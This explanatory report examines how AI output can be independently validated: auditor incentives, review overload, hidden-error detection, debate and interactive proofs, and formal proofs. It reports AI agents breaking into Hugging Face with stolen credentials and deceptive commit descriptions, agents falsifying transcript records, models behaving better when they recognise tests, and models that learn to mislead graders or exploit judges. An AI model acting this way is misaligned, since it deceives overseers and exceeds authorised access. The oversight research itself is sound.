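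The remaining design is **publicly funded assessors**, who have no customers to lose. A Fortune commentary (2026) compares AI companies with drug companies, which do not get the final say on whether their clinical trials were good enough. Critics usually object that agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that the agencies' rules go out of date. Public assessors may also lose little by being wrong or slow. Gujarat's regulator, for instance, gave the audit reports only a cursory review because it had stopped believing them. A defender can answer that a public body may hire outside experts and have others repeat some of their work, as the experiment did, as long as the evaluated company doesn't pick them.

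Charitable funding also has complications. AVERI, a non-profit that OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Its donors included an AI insurer and current and former employees of the leading AI companies.

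The designs can also work together. Brundage thinks insurers or investors might make AI companies hire auditors. If the insurer chose the auditor before agreeing to cover a developer, the auditor would be working for a company that loses money when the auditor hides a fault. For ordinary harms, this looks better than a verifier paid by the developer. But no developer, auditor or insurer has enough to lose to match the largest harms, so public assessors or money set aside in advance seem unavoidable for those.

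### When penalties make validators worse

A validator that pays only for the faults it misses has every reason to reject good work. Suppose it thinks there is a probability p that a product is faulty. If it passes a faulty product, it loses L, and if it rejects a good one, it loses c. Rejecting is cheaper whenever

p > c ÷ (c + L).

If a missed fault costs the validator $1 million and a wrongful rejection costs it $100,000 in complaints and lost business, it will reject anything it thinks is more than 9% likely to be faulty. If wrongful rejections cost it nothing, it will reject whenever it has any doubt, and the developer and its customers will bear the cost of the wrongful rejections.

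This may have happened at the accounting firms. If the offices judged their smaller clients objectively, as Reynolds and Francis assumed, then some of the extra warnings went to larger clients that didn't deserve them. The accuracy pay in Gujarat avoided part of this problem because it rewarded auditors for matching a second measurement rather than fining them for missed violations, so they gained nothing by routinely exaggerating pollution.

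Validators can also respond by saying less. A firm that fears lawsuits will be tempted to report that it "found no evidence of serious problems in the time available", which is almost impossible to prove wrong. Other firms will decline the work, and they may be the careful ones. Raising standards can backfire too. In the economic model of *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, auditors do better work when courts award larger damages, but stricter standards lead some of the less skilled auditors to do worse work, presumably because an auditor who can't meet the standard has less reason to come close. Average quality may then fall.

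A validator needs to be accountable for wrongful rejections as well as missed faults, and its statement has to be specific enough that it could turn out to be false.

### Being right and being believed

A validator can be right without being liable for mistakes. A tenant with a calendar could show that the letting agency's program is a day early, even though nobody pays her to check it and she would suffer no penalty for getting it wrong. The engineers who did the backchecks in Gujarat were paid, but Duflo and colleagues mention no penalty for inaccurate readings, and they still treated those readings as the truth.

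The tenant doesn't need anyone's trust either, because anyone who doubts her can count the days. Most people who read a safety certificate for an AI model can't repeat the validator's work, and the company may not let them see it, so they have to decide whether to believe the validator. Simunic and Stein make the same point about investors, who never see the details of an audit and have to judge its credibility by something they can see, such as the auditor's name.

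A validator that accepts a penalty for being wrong can give strangers a reason to believe its verdict. Suppose a validator charges $100,000 to certify a system and agrees to forfeit $1 million if the certificate proves wrong. A careful validator, whose certificates are wrong 2% of the time, expects to forfeit an average of $20,000 per certificate and still makes a profit. A careless one, wrong 30% of the time, expects to forfeit $300,000 and would do better to stay out of the business. The offer is therefore some evidence that the validator is careful, even to strangers who know nothing about its methods.

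But this depends on mistakes coming to light. If only one wrong certificate in ten were discovered, the careless validator would expect to lose $30,000 and would make a profit too. Somebody also has to act on the mistakes that are discovered. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that America's financial regulator charged the auditor in only 93 of 533 cases in which a company had misreported its finances, although they note that the auditor would not have been at fault in all of them. And a careless validator that believes it is careful will accept the penalty anyway, at least until it starts losing money.

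The penalty can come from outside the courts. Rothenberg notes that auditors in some countries face almost no legal liability, and that researchers have suggested reputation motivates them instead. But reputation takes time to build, and few of the organisations that evaluate AI companies have existed for long. Until their past verdicts prove right or wrong, an outsider who can't repeat their work has more reason to believe the evaluators that would lose something by being wrong.

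## Does more complex output make outside checking harder?

A tenant can check one end date with a calendar. But suppose the letting agency asks its model for software to run the whole business and gets 50,000 lines of code. A checker may not have time to read it all, and the reasoning behind any one part may be too long or obscure to follow. Some mistakes may look just like correct code. The model might also detect when it is being tested and behave better than usual.

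The word "complexity" often covers several difficulties that have different remedies. For example, asking for less code would leave less to read but wouldn't expose a mistake that looks right. The evaluated system here is a model, or an agent built on one. The company behind it matters only where it has a stake in the test.

### More output than anyone can read

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in. By the end of the study there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The number of reviewers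 had grown only 1.5 times.

The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became more likely to approve a change without comment, and the share of pull requests they commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%.

For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. The number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, so each reviewer was commenting on about as many as before. But the number without a human comment rose from 61 to about 245, and the number that no human reviewed at all rose from 11 to about 99.

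It is not clear that this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of a rush of bug fixes in the fortnight after AI-written changes went in. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Somebody also has to notice a fault before anyone undoes the change, so the share of undone changes could stay low if people read less of the code.

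*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a split between software developers who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people accountable at every step. The company StrongDM is in the first group, and its instructions to its AI agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

The investigators at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues, had much more to read. In July 2026, while taking a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had six days on site. Many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty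 years to read full-time.

The AI agents assigned to do the reading wrote well over a thousand pages of their own analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

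A second opinion from the same model did not always help. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's report did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, since other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors.

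The volume made the investigation's results less reliable, in some parts more than others, but did not prevent the investigation. To check how complete their data were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. Greater volume hardly makes this kind of check harder, because a random sample of 100 is about as informative for seven million messages as for 70,000.

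Sampling is much less useful for finding something rare. If ten of the 70,000 messages had revealed a secret plan, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 1.4% chance of including any of them. A validator can therefore use a sample to estimate how often a model makes a common mistake, even with almost any amount of output, but has to read everything, or trust someone else to, in order to find a single disastrous act.

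### Long and obscure reasoning

A single piece of work can also be too long to check well. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes a test in which six AI judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, tried to find the step where an agent's work went wrong. Their accuracy fell from 63.2% on short scientific tasks to at most 26.8% on long software tasks. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.47 steps on the scientific tasks and 6.9 on the software tasks.

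Science and software runs differ in more than length, but within each field the judges also did worst on the longest runs. Part of this is unavoidable, because a longer run has more steps that a judge could wrongly pick, and a wrong guess can land further from the actual error. A validator who only has to accept or reject the work doesn't need to find the exact step, but one who can't say where the fault is will have trouble convincing the developer that there is one.

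Obscure output is a separate problem for outside checkers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of results, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin".

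The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, which had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. It also revised 14 more. A wrong sign is among the simplest mistakes in mathematics, but to spot one a reader has to follow the argument well enough to know which sign is correct.

Reports differ on who found the error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told reporters that its own audit had found the problems, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Infobae also quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A reader who gives up on an unreadable proof has learned very little about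 whether it contains such errors.

### Mistakes that look right

A short, clearly written answer can still be hard to check if its mistakes are convincing. Some training methods encourage such mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to score well on a measure based on people's ratings, and people sometimes rate wrong answers highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that models trained on such a measure learned to persuade human graders even when their answers were wrong.

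For comparison, the researchers also trained models by rewarding them only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly and sometimes fell. On one task, their explanations were so unconvincing that graders tended to answer "unsure". The experiment is old for this field, but it shows that training can change how convincing an answer is separately from whether it is right.

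Greater capability might also make a model's mistakes more convincing. This is hard to measure because a strong model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes may be hard to spot only because the problems are hard. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed this by having 15 models solve the same 4,444 problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They compared how well judges caught mistakes using only the problems that every model had answered incorrectly at least once.

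Judges caught far fewer of the stronger models' mistakes. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty mostly affected how often the judges accepted correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught.

Zhou and colleagues then looked at the mistakes. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, which the judge could notice. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so everything after the mistake supported it. Similarly, the letting agency's model misread the notice clause once and wrote twenty tests that agreed with the misreading.

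The two Qwen models come from the same company, so the 17% may partly reflect shared errors. But nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, including on questions of general knowledge and logic, so shared errors can't be the whole explanation. More importantly, every judge was a language model, most with no more than 72 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how human experts would have done.

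Bayes' rule gives the effect on a buyer. Suppose the weaker model is wrong half the time and the stronger one 10% of the time, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from either. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, the judge would reduce the share of wrong answers from 50% to 25% for the weaker model, but only from 10% to 8.8% for the stronger one. The stronger model's answers are still better, but the judge contributes almost nothing to their accuracy.

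Research on mathematical proofs suggests the same. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), weaker models mostly made errors of syntax, which a program can find, while the strongest models mostly made errors of meaning. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human experts gave many university-level proofs about three-quarters of the marks. These proofs had a sound structure and looked plausible, but contained a few subtle gaps that invalidated the argument.

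*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on reasoning that contained a contradiction, an invented fact or a missing step, and both groups found missing steps the hardest to detect. A contradiction is visible in the text, but to notice a missing step the reader has to know what should be there.

*The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) is weaker evidence. Its method looks for signs of failure in a model's written reasoning before the final answer. It flagged about 80% of the failed attempts by each of two smaller models but only 35.7% of those by Llama3-70B. However, the larger model may have been working on harder problems.

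How much a better checker helps may depend on the kind of error. Zhou and colleagues found that, when a strong model wrote the output, checking by GPT-4o improved the results little more than checking by a small open model. But *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports that better checkers caught far more invented figures. Five models searched for 346 of these in material that other AI agents had produced. The weakest caught 51% and the strongest 87%.

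The paper argues that no model could reach 100% by judging plausibility alone. The scores don't prove this, since the next model might score higher still, but some wrong figures look plausible. If tenants owe the letting agency £41,200 and a report gives the figure as £43,700, a judge needs the accounts to catch the mistake. It also needs the contract to tell when a notice period starts.

There is also some evidence that checking remains easier than doing the work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult maths problems. The share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models did better than that, but the result doesn't show how many of the wrong steps they caught.

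### What two papers' authors knew

Human experts with the right knowledge can still confidently reject sophisticated work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power. Researchers who had written the original papers then scored the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

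These reviewers had spent months on the same questions. Their own findings were not on the web, so the agent could not look them up. They also knew the earlier research well enough to tell what was new and how much evidence a good paper would need.

One question was how to detect when the data fed into a certain kind of model no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example. He also recognised that the agent's contribution was a fraction of what an earlier paper had already done.

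But the agent could also send its drafts to AI reviewers, and they raised many of the same objections as the experts. One wrote that the failure of six hand-designed statistics did not establish that nothing would work, which was essentially Nguyen's point. The AI reviewers listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agent treated them all as about equally important. It added caveats and narrowed its claims when it should have started again. Here, the experts' main advantage seems to have been that they knew which faults mattered. The AI analysts at OpenAI had a similar weakness, since their reports often buried the important findings.

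This may overstate how well the AI reviewers did. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. One of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight.

The experts' verdicts are also limited because they covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the project's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. Repeating one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to one model.

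The larger difficulty is that such reviewers are scarce. Marking a paper this way takdays and requires someone who has already worked on its exact question, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Ordinary peer review is easier to arrange but much less reliable. In two experiments, NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the review.

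### Systems that recognise a test

All of these checks depend on the tested output being typical of what the model produces. It may not be if the model can tell when someone is testing it. The model could behave differently during a test without any intent to deceive, just as people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

Suppose a model breaks an important rule on 4% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the testers will see a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 90% of its tests, they will see 0.4%, so it will look five times safer even though it behaves just as badly in ordinary use.

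More capable models appear to be better at recognising when they are being evaluated. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they consider concealment "increasingly infeasible" with capable models. They acknowledge that this could have affected the agents' behaviour.

A validator can avoid artificial tests by examining records of ordinary work, but the records have to be accurate. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues estimated that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot. They could not rule out that agents had altered records elsewhere without being detected, and they point out that a sufficiently good alteration might leave no trace in the transcript. A validator who relies on such records needs a second set that the agents cannot write to.

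### When the test itself is wrong

Writing tests for capable models is also difficult, and the people who do it make mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through a particular weakness. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. An honest agent with perfect skills would therefore score only 60% to 70%, and a score of 90% would be reason to suspect cheating. Wijk and colleagues note that impossible tasks also push agents to look for ways to cheat.

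Other well-known tests have had similar problems. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its collection of very hard maths problems, to fix errors in 42% of them. The following month OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming ability, were broken.

Errors like these matter more as models improve. Supp 100 tasks make up a test, and the answer key is wrong for five of them, so that correct solutions fail. A model that can solve 10% of the sound tasks will appear to fail about 90 tasks, only five of which have a wrong answer in the key. If a model can solve 95% of the sound tasks, it will appear to fail about ten, and half of those failures will be on tasks with a wrong key. Anyone studying the better model's failures will therefore spend much of their time on errors in the test.

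SWE-bench Pro is an awkward case because OpenAI was checking an outside test of the kind used to evaluate its own models. It had an interest in the result, since a broken task can make its models look worse than they are. That does not make the estimate wrong, and a company that runs strong models on the same tasks many times is well placed to notice broken ones. Outsiders can also examine public tasks themselves rather than rely on the company's judgment.

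A company's interest in the result could still affect which errors come to light. It has good reason to examine the tasks its model failed, and much less reason to examine those it passed. This makes it more likely to notice when a test rejects a working program than when it accepts a broken one. If nobody except the evaluated company audits the test, the errors that count against its model will gradually disappear while those in its favour remain.

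### Output that stays easy to check

Some output is no harder to check when it comes from a more capable model. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication, whoever found them. Similarly, a clerk who doesn't know how a model drew up the letting agency's timetable of viewings can still check that nobody has to be in two places at once.

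Greater capability can make some work easier to check. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the solution comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anyone can run that check without trusting the company, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, writes that producing such formal proofs was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. But Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to write and verify the formal version.

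But only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's later collection came with a formal proof, and Sutherland worries about the rest. Most of what people ask models for has no equivalent of a formal proof. No calculation shows whether a research question was worth asking, or whether a report left out something important.

How hard a check is also depends on what the person wants to know. A tenant who can't read any of the 50,000 lines of code in her letting agency's software can still check her tenancy's end date with a calendar, regardless of how the software calculated it. But she can't use the calendar to find out whether the software is leaking her bank details.

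## Can a weaker checker validate a stronger system?

The factors of 8,051 are harder to find than to check. For a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes, an ordinary computer would need far longer than a lifetime to find the factors by any published method, but it could check them in a fraction of a second by multiplying them. The pair of factors is a *certificate*, meaning evidence that a checker can test quickly without knowing how anyone found it. The system that produced the certificate can be far more capable than the checker, and even dishonest, because a false certificate fails the test.

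A yes-or-no question belongs to the class *NP* if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Can the letting agency fit fifty viewings into Tuesday without a clash?" belongs to NP, because a timetable with no clashes proves that the answer is yes.

Many real questions have no known short certificate that a weaker checker could verify. If a model says that no timetable works, no known kind of short certificate would prove every such claim, so the checker might have to try every arrangement. Whether a move in Go is the best one depends on every possible reply, every reply to those replies, and so on. "Is this software safe to use?" isn't precise enough for anyone to say what a certificate would contain.

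### Random questions

A checker can do more if it can ask questions. In an *interactive proof*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, a verifier with little computing power questions a *prover* that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The verifier picks some of its questions at random and accepts a small chance of error.

Suppose a door opens if at least one of two switches is on. If x and y are each 1 when their switch is on and 0 when it is off, the formula x + y − xy equals 1 when the door opens and 0 when it doesn't. Adding up the formula over all four possible settings gives 3, the number of settings that open the door, but a lying prover claims the total is 4.

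1. The verifier asks the prover to leave x open and add up the two settings of y. The true result is x + 1, which gives 1 and 2 for the two settings of x, or 3 in total. To get a total of 4, the prover must send something else, such as 2x + 1, which gives 1 and 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and uses it for x. No switch can be set to 7, but the formula still works. The prover's version gives 15, where the true one would give 8, so the prover now has to defend 15.
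3. The verifier asks for the formula with x fixed at 7 and y open. The true answer is 7 − 6y, which gives 7 and 1, or 8 in total. To reach 15, the prover sends 7 + y instead.
4. The verifier picks another random number for y, say 20. The prover's formula gives 27. The verifier puts 7 and 20 into the original formula, gets −113 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight-line formulas agree at one point at most, so in each round at most one of the 101 possible numbers lets the prover's lie pass, and the verifier misses the lie less than 2% of the time overall. With 100 switches there would be about 10³⁰ settings, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds and one calculation of its own.

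The prover's power doesn't help it as long as it can't predict the random numbers. If it had known that the first number would be 0, it could have sent 2x + 1, which has the correct value at x = 0, and answered honestly from then on. The verifier would then have accepted 4.

In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this kind of check to a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, means interactive proofs can settle exactly those questions. One example is which player can force a win from a given position in Go, if the rules limit the number of moves.

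### Two provers in separate rooms

The verifier can check even more if it questions two provers that cannot communicate. For example, a map of four countries that all border one another needs four colours to keep neighbours different, but two provers might claim that three are enough.

The verifier picks one of the six borders at random and asks the first prover for the colours of the two countries on it, which must differ. It then tosses a coin to choose one of those countries and asks the second prover for its colour, which must match the first prover's answer.

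The second prover is told only the name of one country, so its answers amount to a fixed colouring of the map. With three colours for four countries, at least one border has the same colour on both sides, and the verifier picks that border one time in six. The first prover then has to name two different colours, so it contradicts the second prover about at least one of the two countries. The coin picks that country at least half the time, so the verifier catches the lie in at least one round out of twelve on average. Liars would survive 100 rounds about once in 6,000 attempts.

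If the second prover could overhear the first prover's question, the two could agree on different colours for the two sides of whichever border came up, and would pass every round. A single prover answering both questions could do the same.

With only four countries, the verifier could ask for the whole colouring. Separate provers matter when the full answer is too long to read. In 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers let a verifier check every problem in NEXP, a class where the certificate may be exponentially longer than the question. This result is known as MIP = NEXP. On a huge map, a randomly chosen border would rarely be the one with the mistake, so their method has the provers encode the answer in a way that spreads any mistake across much of the encoding.

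The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, so two copies of one AI model would qualify if they couldn't communicate. That is hard to guarantee, as OpenAI's agents showed when they exchanged messages during the attack on Hugging Face. The larger obstacle is that both theorems require an exactly stated question, and nobody can turn "Is this contract fair?" into a formula.

### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a version that works in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. In one example, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument until it reaches something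 she can judge for herself, rather than consider every argument for every destination.

They also show how this could work for a long calculation. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The true counts are 95 up to 500 and 73 above it, so at least one of Alice's counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. She splits that range the same way, and after about ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number. The judge only has to add up the counts and test whether one number is prime.

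In theory, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. If the judge evaluated answers directly, it could settle only questions in NP.

For debates in ordinary language there is no such theorem. Irving and colleagues rested their hopes on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they said that only experiments could show where this holds. They listed several ways it might fail:

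- The judge may believe whatever she already wanted to believe.
- One debater may be so much stronger that the other can't expose its lies. Using two copies of one model would prevent this, though copies may share an error that neither points out.
- The question may call for weighing many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate follows one line of argument.
- The decisive fact may be out of reach. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin.

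The original theory also assumed that the honest debater could take an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this assumption with debates that an honest side can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar that takes exponentially many.

### How debate has done in experiments

Early results looked very good. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges to choose between two answers to a question about a story the judges had not read. Two AI debaters that had read the story each argued for a different answer, and a program marked the quotations that matched the text exactly. In the control, called *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, right or wrong.

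| | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. But these judges were at a disadvantage because they couldn't see the text, not because they couldn't understand it, and the verified quotations showed them parts of it.

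*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's answer was assigned at random. Consultancy is a weak baseline under that rule, because the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. When the judges could see all the information, debate did not consistently beat letting them answer the question on their own.

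Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* how the chance of successful oversight falls as the gap in ability between overseer and system grows. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. They had AI models play four games in which one side tries to deceive and the other tries to prevent the deception.

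They used the results to estimate how well a chain of overseers could do, with a trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Across a 400-point gap, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time at debate, 13.5% at the party game Mafia, 10.0% at finding back doors hidden in code and 9.4% at stopping a simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would score 50%. Larger gaps generally lowered the estimates. The chain also fails if any link fails, so a chain of five links that each held 90% of the time would hold only 59% of the time.

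These percentages are projections from lines fitted to older models that had been told to act as adversaries, so I put little weight on them. The differences between the games are more useful, because they show that a gap in ability weakens some kinds of check more than others. In debate, greater ability helped the judges but not the debaters. In the back-door game, it helped the attackers more than the defenders.

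Three experiments from 2026 help explain when debate works. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judges could see everything. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, and the judges in those pairings accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than when they heard only from the solver.

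In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Those judges also tended to accept the critic's objection without testing it. In the successful pairings, the critic might name an input on which the program failed, and the judge could check it. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique is probably enough. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

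Judging is harder during training, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge approves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker Gemini judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

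But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but also restricted useful explanations. The researchers think that training by debate will usually end with the critic exploiting the judge unless somebody limits the players.

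There is modest evidence that debate helps human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technological topics that few people know about, and had about half of the judges start with a false belief. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, where random guessing would score 50%. A single adviser made no significant difference. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

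Results were mixed for AI judges. Starting from their own beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Letting several copies of one model discuss the debate didn't help, because they tended to join the majority whether or not it was right.

Debate seems to help most when it leads the judge to something she can check herself, such as a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. If she has to decide based on which side sounds better, a stronger system has more room to mislead her.

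### Checking a proof of any length

In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, the author writes a theorem in a formal language, along with a proof in which every step follows one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the *kernel* then checks the steps one by one, without having to weigh anyone's arguments. Checking a longer proof takes more time but doesn't require more insight. The kernel could not have found the proof, but it can check each step without any information about the step's purpose or the proof's overall strategy.

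People can write the proof with any tool, including an AI model they don't trust, because a proof with a bad step fails the kernel's check. They do have to trust the kernel, which is short enough for specialists to read in full. They can run the proof through a second kernel that somebody else wrote, much as Wheeler used a second compiler. They also have to trust the rules themselves, which, as Gödel's theorem implies, cannot prove their own consistency.

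The kernel checks whether the formal statement follows from the rules, but not whether it means what its readers think it means. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the author has declared them as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem that differs from the intended one, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. It will also accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, since there are no such primes.

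### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematical releases in 2026 tested whether a weaker checker can validate a stronger system. In August it published solutions to ten old problems, all with proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the word an author uses to leave a step unproved. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and formal proofs, although its model had generated the arguments.

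The October release of 722 manuscripts was much larger and less thoroughly checked, since fewer than half of the main results came with a formal proof. A reader can check a formal proof by running the kernel, without understanding the manuscript. A wrong sign like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts would make a formal proof fail if the argument depended on it. When a result has no formal proof, readers have to follow the argument. OpenAI had written in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review".

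Even where a formal proof exists, people have to make several checks that the kernel can't:

- They have to compare the formal statement with the original problem, including every definition it uses.
- They have to look for extra assumptions, which Lean can list for them.
- They have to confirm that the manuscript claims the same thing as the formal version.
- They have to find out whether the result is new and whether it matters, neither of which a formal proof can establish, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out.

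Someone who knows the problem well can do most of this without following the proof, and the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But there are 372 groups of results. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a formal proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified results first.

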